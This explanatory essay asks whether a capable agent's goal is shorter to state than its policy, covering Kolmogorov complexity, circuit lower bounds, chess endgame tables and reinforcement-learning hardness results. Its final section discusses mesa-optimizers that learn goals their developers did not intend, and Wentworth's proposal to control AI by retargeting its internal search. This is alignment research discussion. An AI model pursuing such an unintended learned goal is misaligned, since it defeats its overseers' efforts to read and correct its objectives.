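# Whether a capable agent's goal is simpler to state than its behaviour

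## What it means for a goal to be simpler than a policy

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. People who oversee a capable agent would like to know beforehand what it will do. Checking its behaviour case by case soon becomes hopeless, because it might meet too many situations and its best actions may be ones the overseer would never have thought of. Some researchers hope that all this behaviour follows from a much shorter description, consisting of what the agent is trying to bring about and a general method for working out how. The overseer could then read the statement of the goal instead of checking most of the behaviour. Other researchers doubt that systems produced by machine learning contain any such statement, separate from the rest of the system. They disagree partly about the facts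 and partly about the word "simple", which can mean several things.

### Policy, goal, world model and planner

Suppose a courier robot works in a building of 100 rooms, arranged in ten rows of ten, with doors in some of the walls between neighbouring rooms. The robot's *policy* is the rule for what it does in every situation it could meet. Here, that is a list of which door to take next from each of the 100 rooms. Its *goal* is what its actions serve to bring about, such as ending up in room 57. Researchers often write a goal as a reward function or utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. This robot's rule could give one point for standing in room 57 and nothing for standing anywhere else. The robot's *world model* is its representation of how the world responds to its actions, in this case a floor plan.

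The *planner* is the procedure that turns a goal and a world model into actions. One possible planner labels room 57 with a 0, its neighbours with a 1, their unlabelled neighbours with a 2, and so on until every reachable room has a number. The robot then always moves to a neighbouring room with a lower number. This is a simple case of *search*, which is planning that compares options or solves subproblems to find a course of action that scores well on a goal. If the goal were room 12 instead, many of the 100 entries in the policy would change, but the floor plan and the labelling procedure would stay the same.

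Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise the same parts in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their world model consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of state and action, a policy π assigns an action to each state, and a planner p is a function from reward functions to policies, so that p(R) = π. The planner may be a poor one, because p includes any biases and mistakes in how the agent pursues its goal.

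### The hope, and the claim that rewards are succinct

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated the hope with chess. A weak player watching Garry Kasparov, who had until recently been the world's strongest player, cannot predict his next move but can confidently predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for him. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any single turn but can be quite sure of arriving.

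The spectator can make such a forecast because they know what Kasparov is aiming at and that he is good enough to achieve it against this opponent. The forecast covers only what the goal specifies. For example, the passenger who knows that the friend is driving to the airport cannot infer from this how fast the friend will drive.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had made a related claim in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), a paper on extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The courier example shows robustness and transferability more clearly than succinctness. If someone bricks up a door, some entries in the policy send the robot into a wall, but "room 57" is still the right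 destination. The same goal also works for a robot that can use the windows as well, though the old policy would be of little use to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann repeat the claim but hedge it, saying that the reward function is "usually" more succinct than the policy, especially in planning tasks. The hedge is needed because whether a goal is shorter than a policy depends on the task and on what "short" means.

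### Three meanings of "simple"

*Description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity and usually written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) defines it as K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : f(p) = x}, where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p and f is the computer that runs it. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has a tiny description length because a one-line program can print it. Description length depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference never exceeds a constant, the length of a translator between them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large, so comparisons of description length are meaningful only if the language wasn't chosen to produce a particular result.

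*Circuit size* measures how much computation a function takes by counting the elementary operations in a fixed network that computes it. A ten-line program with a loop can run for a trillion steps, but a circuit has no loops, so it may need a trillion parts to do the same computation. Rathmanner and Hutter use chess to show this gap in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). The method for perfect play is easy to state: a player follows every line of play to its end and works back, assuming the best move for each side. But there are more possible chess games than atoms in the universe, and they see no foreseeable future in which a computer could work through the whole tree. Circuit size matters for neural networks because a single pass through an ordinary network performs a limited number of operations, however short a program for the same task might be.

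Finally, a goal can be simple in the sense that it sits in one place in the agent's mechanism, where a person can read it and change it without disturbing the planner. *Factoring* here means a division of that mechanism into a goal part and a planner part that someone can change separately.

A system can easily have one of these properties without the other. One courier robot could run the labelling procedure on a floor plan, while another carries only the finished list of 100 doors. They would behave identically, so their policies would have the same description length, since K depends only on the function and not on the machinery that computes it. Only the first robot would have a slot containing the number 57. An inspector could follow the second robot's list from door to door and see where it leads, but that would be inferring a goal from behaviour, which has serious difficulties of its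 own.

To check an agent's goal, a person needs it to be written somewhere they can read it. A short description length helps, because nobody can review a goal that is too long to read, but it guarantees only that some short program states the goal. The agent's own mechanism may contain nothing that resembles that program. Circuit size instead determines which policies a network of a given size could compute at all.

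### The description-length inequality

One relation between these quantities holds for every agent whose policy comes from a goal, a world model and a planner:

K(policy) ≤ K(goal) + K(world model) + K(planner) + constant

Joining the shortest programs for the three parts end to end, and adding an instruction to run the planner on the other two, gives a program that produces the policy. The shortest program for the policy can therefore be no longer than this one. The constant covers the added instruction and does not depend on the agent. Each program has to mark its own end so that the computer can tell where the next begins; otherwise the sum needs a small extra term. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the same observation when they note that applying a planner to a reward function adds little complexity.

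Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a version for optimal policies. The description length of the simplest policy that earns the highest possible reward over t steps is at most that of the environment, including its reward function, plus that of t, plus a constant. His proof uses a program that takes a description of the environment, simulates it for t steps under every possible policy, and keeps one that earns the most reward. The program needs t to determine when to stop. The planner has no separate term because exhaustive search is the same short program in every environment, so its length is included in the constant.

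Hernández-Orallo calls the bound "very loose", and the courier example illustrates this. The policy written as a list takes 200 bits, two for each of the 100 rooms, because no room has more than four doors. Specifying the goal, one room out of 100, takes seven bits. The floor plan takes 180 bits, one for each inner wall to record whether it has a door, and the labelling procedure might take two or three thousand bits as ordinary program text. The right-hand side of the bound is therefore much larger than the left, and in a building this small it is shorter to write out the list.

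If the building has a million rooms in a square grid, the list grows to two million bits, while the goal takes 20 bits and the planner stays the same length. If the doors follow no pattern, the floor plan also takes nearly two million bits. The policy is then much longer than the goal, as Ng and Russell would expect, but its extra length is the length of the floor plan. If every wall has a door, the floor plan can be stated in a sentence, and so can the policy, which is to walk to the goal's row and then along it.

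Discussions of the subject often miss this. Write K(policy | world model, planner) for the length of the shortest program that produces the policy when the world model and the planner are already to hand. Then

K(policy | world model, planner) ≤ K(goal) + constant

Someone who already has the floor plan and the labelling procedure can work out the whole list of doors from the room number, so the list takes no more information to specify than the room number does. When a policy is long and its goal is short, the extra length must therefore come from the world model and the planner. Calling the reward more succinct than the policy compares a goal that contains no knowledge of the world with a policy that has this knowledge built in. The comparison is fair when the agent can acquire the knowledge itself, as a robot can by exploring the building. It is less reassuring for an overseer who checks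 only the goal, because errors in the world model or the planner can still cause harm. For example, a courier with a harmless destination can still fall down the stairs if the floor plan omits the stairwell.

The inequality also shows that moves can surprise a spectator, as Kasparov's do, even when the policy behind them has a short description. Perfect chess play has one, because the rules, the goal of winning and exhaustive search can all be stated briefly. A spectator who cannot predict perfect play has enough information but too little computing time. Kasparov does not search exhaustively. Like other human players and trained networks, he depends on *heuristics*, shortcuts that steer or replace search. A planner full of heuristics can be the longest term in the sum. It may also be hard to separate from the goal, since a shortcut like "put rooks on open files" is useful only to a player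 who is trying to win at chess. The inequality still holds for such an agent, but it does not show that part of the goal has ended up inside the planner.

The inequality stops being a guide when running time matters. Hernández-Orallo cautions that the bound in his companion result, about sequences of actions, would fail under a measure such as Levin's Kt, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. His example is again chess, where a player who knows the rules, and even the opponent's moves, still faces a hard computation to find the quickest win.

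### Policies that are simpler than their goals

The inequality allows a policy to be far shorter than the goal it serves. For example, a diner might have a separate enjoyment score for each of a million dishes, all above zero and following no pattern, and a score of zero for not eating. Writing down that goal takes a million numbers, but the best policy is just to eat whatever is served.

Hernández-Orallo describes an environment that emits an endless stream of patternless signals and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The environment is complex because no short program reproduces the stream, but the best policy is just to copy each signal.

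The diner's policy would serve a much shorter goal equally well: one point for eating and none for fasting. Every policy fits some goal about as short as itself. Armstrong and Mindermann construct one by giving one point to whatever action the policy takes in each state and none to any other action. A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces the policy exactly. This goal only restates the policy, so reading it would save an overseer no effort. A goal that fits an agent's behaviour therefore helps only if it is much shorter than the policy.

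*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) builds a test on that idea. It treats a reward function as simple when it is sparse, meaning it scores only a few of the possible state changes. The test compares how often a policy is optimal for sparse random rewards with how often it is optimal for unrestricted random rewards. In one set-up, the sparse rewards cover one state change in a hundred. A point for reaching room 57 would count as sparse, whereas the copied-out goal needs an entry for all 100 rooms. Unlike description length, sparsity can be counted, but it is a crude substitute. If every dish scored exactly 7, the diner's scores would be short to state but still dense.

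Some short rules correspond to no goal at all, at least when a goal must assign a reward to each single step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". Walking north forever follows this rule, and so does walking east forever. Any reward that made both optimal would make north and east equally good at every point, so a walker who switched between them would do just as well while breaking the rule. Such a reward also can't make an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only best way to play. A goal that scores whole histories could capture the walking rule, but it is a more complicated kind of goal.

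### Seven-piece chess endings

Chess endings let us compare the size of a goal with the size of a policy using real files. An endgame table records the result under perfect play of every legal position with up to a given number of pieces, including kings. The standard Syzygy tables also record how far away the next capture or pawn move is when both sides play correctly. A player can look up the position that each legal move would produce and pick the best, so the tables amount to a perfect policy for these endings.

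There are 423,836,835,667,331 distinct positions with seven pieces. The tables take up 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's announcement on the chess server Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, by Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, gives 17 tebibytes, the same amount in binary units. The tables are already heavily compressed, to about 0.35 bits per position.

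The program that fills such a table works backwards from checkmate. Ronald de Man, who wrote the Syzygy generator, explains the method in about a page in Gomboc's forum thread *endgame table generation*. The program first marks every checkmate as a loss for the side to move. It then marks a position as a win if any move from it leads to a lost position for the opponent. A position with a move into one of those wins might be a loss, so the program checks all the moves from it and marks it as a loss only if every move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, for which the tables already exist.

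H.G. Muller published a complete small generator in C in *End-Game Table Bases*. The page, including the explanation, is about 21,500 characters long. For a five-piece ending, the program fills a table of 268 million bytes in a few minutes, so its output is about 12,000 times longer than the page. The program handles at most five pieces and leaves out pawns, whose double steps, promotions and en passant captures take extra code. A generous estimate for a full seven-piece generator is a hundred times as much text, or about two megabytes. The seven-piece tables would still be more than eight million times longer.

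In the terms of the inequality, the goal is checkmate, the world model is the way the pieces move, and the planner is the backward sweep. All three fit in the program, and adding a piece to the board barely lengthens any of them. The table grows much faster. Lichess' *Op1*, an article about a partial set of eight-piece tables, reports nearly a hundred times as many positions with eight pieces as with seven. In May 2026, de Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated that a full eight-piece set would need 1.5 to 2 petabytes and doubted that anyone would produce it soon.

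By description length, then, the seven-piece policy is tiny. The tables take up terabytes because they store the answers in advance. Generating them took Bojun Guo five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) describes the two extremes of this tradeoff between storage and computing time. A player who searches from scratch needs to store almost nothing, only the number of moves to look ahead, but the time for each position grows exponentially with that number. A stored table gives its answer almost at once but takes up enormous space.

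Gomboc and colleagues tried storage formats closer to a circuit. They converted the win, draw and loss data for five-piece endings into decision diagrams (branching charts that test one bit of the position at a time) and minimised logical formulas. The diagrams took up 783 mebibytes and the formulas 635, both tens of thousands of times the length of Muller's page. These are the smallest sizes that particular compression methods achieved, and a much smaller circuit might exist. Researchers have proved that no small circuit exists for certain other decision problems.

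### Short, findable and understandable

Muller's program sets its goal in the line that lists the pieces in the ending. By convention, the first and last pieces in the list are royal, "the ones you have to capture to win the game", and a king anywhere else in the list is just another piece. The goal is therefore short and can be changed in one place. If a rook replaces Black's king at the head of the list, the program will work out how White can capture that rook. But no line reads "capture the enemy king", and a reader who had the code without Muller's explanation would probably think the line only recorded which pieces were on the board.

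Even a short goal therefore still has to be found, and no general method can do this. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that description length is not computable and that one can only approximate it from above. A short program proves that the shortest one is at most that long, but no procedure can establish, for objects in general, that nothing shorter exists. With a trained network, there is also nobody like Muller to ask about the conventions.

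Someone who finds an agent's goal may still not know what the agent will do. Suppose the courier's goal slot contains the instruction "stop in the room whose number, multiplied by 37 and divided by 101, leaves remainder 5". The instruction is short and the inspector knows where it is, but it takes some arithmetic to see that the robot is heading for room 52. If the multiplication were replaced with a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and the building were large enough, the inspector could have the complete goal and still be unable to name the room before the robot got there.

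## Decision problems with a short goal and no short policy

The files that store perfect play for seven-piece chess endings take up terabytes, but nobody has proved that they must be that large. For some other decision problems, researchers have shown that no good policy has a compact form if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true. In one of these problems, the agent's only goal is to make a single bit equal 1.

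### Decision processes and circuits

These results concern the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It combines a reward function with a world model made of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The past affects what happens next only through the present state. The courier robot's building is a small example, with rooms as states and moves through doors as actions.

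Most interesting processes have too many states to list. Suppose the building has 100 doors that people lock and unlock during the day. A state must now record whether each door is locked as well as which room the robot is in, so there are more than 2¹⁰⁰ states, a 31-digit number. The rules can still be short. If each door's next position depends on only a few things, such as whether it is locked now and whether the robot has just used it, 100 small tables describe how all the doors change.

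A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT from the circuit's inputs or the outputs of earlier gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A policy written as a circuit takes the bits that describe the state and outputs the bits that describe the action. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem that comes in many sizes needs a separate circuit for each size n. Theorists usually count these circuits as small if their size grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

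Polynomial-size circuits can simulate all the standard representations of a policy, including polynomial-size neural networks. The definition also sets no limit on how long it takes to find the circuit. So if no small circuit computes a policy, no small neural network does either, however long it is trained.

### Merlin's problem

Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, built their decision problem out of an Arthur-Merlin game. (The "factored dynamics" of the title are rules made of many small tables, like those for the doors. They have nothing to do with factoring an agent into a goal and a planner.)

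In such a game, Merlin tries to persuade Arthur that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Merlin has unlimited computing power, while Arthur's computation must finish in polynomial time. In each round Arthur flips some coins and shows Merlin the results as a challenge, and Merlin replies with a few bits. At the end Arthur accepts or rejects. If the answer is yes, Merlin must have a strategy that always makes Arthur accept. If the answer is no, Arthur must very probably reject, whatever Merlin does.

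For example, the question might be whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Arthur flips coins to pick a border, and Merlin names the colour on each side of it. If the two colours are the same, or if Merlin contradicts an earlier answer, Arthur has caught him.

Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that a game of this kind exists for every question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. One example is whether the player to move can force a win in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

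Allender and colleagues treat Merlin as the agent and Arthur as the environment. A state is a complete snapshot of Arthur's computer, written as a string of bits: the contents of its memory, the place where it is reading, and the stage it has reached in its program. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and there are three types of step:

- When it is Merlin's turn to speak, the action is the next bit of his reply.
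- When Arthur flips a coin, the outcome is random and the action makes no difference.
- When Arthur is calculating, either action moves the calculation on by one step.

The rules of this process are compact because a simple computer works on one memory cell at a time. Each bit of the next snapshot depends on only a few bits of the present one, however large the memory is. The reward depends on a single bit, which records whether Arthur has accepted. The agent earns one point if that bit is 1 and nothing otherwise, so the best possible expected reward equals the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays perfectly. This probability is 1 if the true answer is yes and close to 0 if it is no.

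The theorem assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. Under this assumption, there is a family of such processes, one for each n, such that for any polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size p(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the optimum. Polynomial-size circuits therefore cannot guarantee even one per cent of the optimum for every n.

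To prove this, Allender and colleagues suppose that small circuits do play Merlin's part passably. A somewhat larger circuit could then simulate the whole game, doing Arthur's calculations, flipping his coins, and using the small circuit for Merlin's messages. It would simulate many games and answer yes if Arthur accepted in any of them.

Suppose, for example, that the small circuit earns a hundredth of the optimum. If the true answer is yes, each game has at least a 1 in 100 chance of ending in acceptance, and the chance that a thousand games all end in rejection is below 1 in 20,000. If the true answer is no, Arthur accepts so rarely, whoever plays Merlin, that the chance of even one acceptance in all the games is negligible. A standard argument then turns the coin-flipping circuit into an ordinary one of about the same size. This contradicts the assumption that no small circuit answers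 the question.

Earlier work had shown only that a good policy is hard to compute from the description of a process. A compact good policy might still always exist and merely be hard to find, just as a map colouring can take a very long search to find but is short to write down. The theorem rules out such a policy for Merlin's problem, so a developer couldn't produce one even with years of computing time for training beforehand.

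Allender and colleagues also note that, under the same assumption, one can choose the underlying question so that every small circuit does badly on a substantial fraction of states. Under a stronger assumption, small circuits cannot come within an exponential factor of the optimum.

### A formula to satisfy, or a chance to give up

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that is easier to picture. It is based on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*. This means that it belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast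 method for every problem in NP.

In their decision process, a state contains a formula with n clauses, the current values of n variables, and a step counter. On the first move the agent can give up, which earns it half a point at the end. Otherwise, it sets the variables one at a time over the next n steps, then earns one point if the values satisfy the formula and nothing if they don't.

A very shallow circuit can compute the reward. It looks up the value of each variable in each clause, checks whether each clause contains a true literal, and combines the results. A similarly shallow circuit can compute the dynamics, because each step only changes one variable and advances the counter. Both are in AC⁰, the class of functions computed by polynomial-size circuits whose depth does not grow with n and whose gates can take any number of inputs.

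The optimal policy is much harder to compute. The agent should try if the formula has a solution and give up otherwise, so finding its best first move means solving the 3-SAT problem. Feng and Zhong prove that computing this move is NP-complete. They then extend the construction to every NP-complete problem by letting the state describe a computer that can branch at each step. The agent's actions choose the branches, and the reward depends on whether the computer accepts.

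The result also extends to neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width cannot represent the optimal policy unless such networks can solve every problem in NP. This holds for both ordinary layered networks and transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as long as the numbers inside them have limited precision. The limit applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its working makes many passes, but if NP has no polynomial-size circuits, any polynomial number of passes would still be too few.

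In the 3-SAT process, an agent that always gives up follows a very simple policy and earns half a point every time, which is at least half the optimum. Only the remaining half point is hard to get. In Merlin's problem, small circuits cannot earn a comparable share of the optimum.

### Easy policies with hard values

Feng and Zhong also constructed a family of problems in which the value function is hard to represent even though the policy is easy. Each state contains a Boolean circuit with fixed inputs and a list of its gate values, all initially unknown. On each move the agent picks a gate, and the process fills in that gate's output if the values feeding into it are known. The agent earns its point if the final gate outputs 1.

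A good policy is to keep picking gates whose inputs are known, and a constant-depth circuit can compute this policy, the reward and the dynamics. The *value function*, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards if it acts optimally, is harder to compute. The value of the starting state depends on the output of the circuit whose gates the agent is picking, and finding that output is *P-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that such problems need many sequential steps, so adding more processors would not help much. An agent can therefore know what to do without being able to tell, in a few steps, whether it will succeed. Feng and Zhong show that the same construction works for any P-complete problem.

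The difference between a reward function and a value function matters to anyone trying to identify an agent's goal. Both assign numbers to states, but the value function depends on the world model and future planning as well as the goal. In the circuit example, the reward depends on one gate and the value depends on the whole circuit.

The two families suggest an ordering by circuit complexity in which the model (the reward and the dynamics) is easiest, the policy is harder and the value function is hardest. When there are few actions, the policy can't be much harder than the value function, because picking the action with the highest value takes little extra circuitry. But the policy can be easier than the model. If the dynamics are complicated and the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, including the simplest one. Feng and Zhong acknowledge this case but consider it pathological.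 The diner who should eat whatever is served is a more ordinary example of a simple policy in a complicated environment.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier shown, without relying on any unproved assumption, that a value function can be harder to compute than the model. In their simplest example, a state is a row of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all are 0. It can reach that state only if the number of 1s is even. To compute the value of a state, a circuit must determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which AC⁰ circuits provably cannot do. The policy is still easy, because the agent can flip any two bits that are 1. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader class of processes, but Feng and Zhong object that neural networks with a fixed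 number of layers can compute the value function there too, so the gap disappears for the systems people train in practice.

Both groups looked for the ordering in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to control bodies such as a two-legged walker. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on five tasks and then fitted small networks to the reward, the dynamics and the value function. The errors were largest for the value function on every task. Feng and Zhong also fitted networks to the policy, using four tasks and several network sizes. In every case, the errors for the policy fell between those for the model and those for the value function.

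This is some evidence that the ordering also holds outside cleverly constructed examples, but the experiments measured fitting error, not circuit size. The "optimal" policy was also the output of a trained neural network, so a network of moderate size can represent it.

### The unproved assumptions

The theorems about policies all depend on conjectures. The best known is that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. The claim that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits is stronger, because a circuit can have the results of any amount of preparation built into it. Allender and colleagues need only the weaker claim that some PSPACE problems have no such circuits. PSPACE contains NP and probably much more, so this could be true even if every NP problem had small circuits.

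AI systems have recently settled many old questions in this field, but not these. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on their complexity theory blog, that there was no good approach to it. They point out that proving P ≠ NP would require showing that every possible set of neural network weights, and every other efficient algorithm, fails on some NP problem.

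One conjecture that has been proved is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply instead of computing AND, OR and NOT. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs on 23 November. Fortnow and Gasarch write in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

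A month earlier, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) had refuted a different conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a method that an internal Claude model discovered. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation in the same week. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), the exponent in OpenAI's running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n.

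The theorems about policies still hold, because the new running time grows faster than any polynomial. But the refutation made some experts a little less sure of the remaining conjectures. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% afterwards, then raised it to 96% after the algebraic result (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

### Short programs that run too long

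All of this is consistent with the description-length inequality, by which a policy takes no more information to specify than its goal, world model and planner together. In Merlin's problem all three are short. A program for the optimal policy needs Arthur's rules, the instruction to make one bit read 1, and an exhaustive planner. The planner goes through every possible course of the game, averages over Arthur's coin flips and picks the reply with the best average. It needs little memory, since it can follow one line of play at a time. The optimal policy for the 3-SAT process has an equally short program, which tries every combination of values.

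These programs take too long to run. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a computer checking a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years. The same policy can therefore have a tiny description length and, if the conjectures hold, a circuit size that grows faster than any polynomial. The endgame tables show a similar contrast, but the evidence there covers only the compression methods people have tried, whereas the theorem for Merlin's problem rules out every compact circuit.

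Results of this kind describe how size grows with n, but they don't establish the size at any particular n. The new 3-SAT algorithms show how little bearing such growth rates can have on practice. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's method with the best bound is still an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Similarly, the theorem of Allender and colleagues doesn't establish how large a circuit must be to play Merlin well when n is 100.

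### Agents with limited computation

An ideal agent's goal can be far shorter than any usable form of its policy. A perfect Merlin wants one bit to be 1. Someone who knows this, and knows how good he is, can predict that Arthur will accept whenever the true answer is yes. But for large enough games, nobody could write out Merlin's replies in advance, either as a table or as a network of reasonable size. The passenger on the way to the airport is in a similar position, although someone might be able to write down all the turns.

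Real agents are different because their computation is limited. A trained network is a circuit small enough to build. If its task is as hard as Merlin's problem, the theorem implies that the network does not carry out the optimal policy, so "this goal, pursued perfectly" does not describe it. The policy it does carry out can be fully described by its weights and the code that runs them. Ten billion 16-bit weights take up 20 gigabytes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a real agent's policy is too large to write down.

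A real agent has to use approximations, and an accurate description of it must include them. For example, an agent might play the 3-SAT game with one of today's practical solvers and a time limit of one minute. These solvers guess a value for a variable and work out the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they add a clause that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it. If the solver finds a solution within the minute, the agent tries, and otherwise it gives up.

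On many formulas this agent will behave exactly like the ideal one. All the hard problems described here are worst-case constructions, and the formulas that people want to solve are often much easier. Fortnow and Gasarch (2025), in *AI and Intro Theory*, observe that good tools can now solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems. Feng and Zhong compare their 3-SAT process to driving. The formula stands for fixed conditions such as roads and weather, and the variables stand for what the car controls. But they do not show that real roads produce hard formulas, and nobody has shown that most tasks we give AI systems contain anything like Merlin's problem.

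On other formulas the solver will run out of time, and the agent will give up although a solution exists. To predict when this will happen, an observer needs to know how the solver chooses its guesses, how fast the computer is and how long the agent will wait. The goal gives one point for a solution and half a point for giving up, and includes none of this information. In the inequality, the extra information belongs to the planner, and it can easily take up more space than the goal.

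How much this matters to an overseer depends on whether the shortcuts work for other goals. The solver applies the same rules whatever a formula stands for, so its owner can use it for a school timetable or a chip design. Someone who has studied the solver once can use that knowledge for every new target. The rule "put rooks on open files", by contrast, is useless outside chess. The theorems show that an agent facing a hard enough problem must take shortcuts, but not which kind it will take or whether training favours a general method of search.

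## The proposal to redirect a trained system's internal search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed controlling advanced AI systems by finding the part of a trained agent's mechanism that holds its goal and writing in a different one. If the agent plans with shortcuts that work for many goals, it would pursue the new goal with the same skill. The strategy, which Wentworth called "Just Retarget the Search", depends on *retargetable search*, a search procedure that accepts many goals as input and plans for whichever one it receives. The courier robot's labelling procedure is an example, since it works as well for room 12 as for room 57. Researchers disagree about whether training produces anything like retargetable search inside a neural network.

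### Three steps and two assumptions

Developers train a neural network by choosing a measure of performance and running a procedure, usually *gradient descent*, that changes the network's weights in many small steps to improve its score. They do not write a goal into the network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what happens if the trained network runs an optimization process towards a goal of its own, and called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its goal is whatever happened to score well in training, which may not be what the developers wanted. For example, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might come to seek either doors or red things. Its scores would look the same either way until it met a blue door.

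Hubinger and colleagues use *inner alignment* to mean matching the network's own goal to the training measure. *Outer alignment* means choosing a measure that captures what people want.

Wentworth proposes solving the inner problem by editing the trained system directly. This requires very good interpretability tools, which work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Developers would use these tools to find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". They would then find the AI's search process and rewire it to use that concept as its goal. In the courier robot with a goal slot, this means overwriting 57 with 12.

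The plan assumes that the AI has a suitable concept. Wentworth bases this on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that some summaries of the world are so useful that very different minds will all arrive at them. His standard example, which he repeats in his yearly research update *The Plan* (2025), is a box of gas. The molecules' collisions soon wipe out any detailed knowledge of how they were moving, so only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, still help with prediction. That is as true for a superintelligence as for a human. Extending the argument from the energy of a gas to the intentions of a user is a considerable extrapolation.

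The plan also assumes that training has produced a retargetable search, for which Wentworth relies on the arguments of Hubinger and colleagues.

Even if both assumptions hold, developers still have to choose the target, so outer alignment remains unsolved. Wentworth expects that they would have to build it by combining the AI's own concepts, and he guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". They would probably also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search is only partly formed, to keep a misaligned AI from emerging first. He does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

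If either assumption fails, Wentworth thinks many rival schemes will have serious problems too, and the AI may turn out not to be very dangerous. The second claim holds only if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search, which some of his critics doubt.

### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimizing.

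Their main argument for expecting mesa-optimizers is that search compresses a policy. Some tasks need a very complicated policy, while training procedures tend to favour simple networks. A network that searches for good actions can be simpler than the policy it carries out, because it needs to contain only a method for finding the actions. Suppose training uses a single long maze, which the network receives as input. A list of every turn would be long, but a general method for finding paths is short. If the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, training might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it has seen only one.

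By the description-length inequality, the path-finding method produces this saving only if the network receives the maze as input and so doesn't have to store it.

They also argue that varied tasks favour search, and illustrate this with a simple model. Let P be the amount of optimization the training procedure can apply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The task has N different situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits of training, and the training procedure spreads what is left over the N situations. The optimization applied to each situation is then

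(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this largest. Suppose that P is 1,000, that f(x) is 20x, and that the network can do at most 50 bits of searching. With ten situations, training does best to build in the answers, which gives each situation 100 bits. Producing the full 50 bits of search would use up the whole budget and leave each situation with only those 50. With a thousand situations, built-in answers provide one bit each, while search still provides 50.

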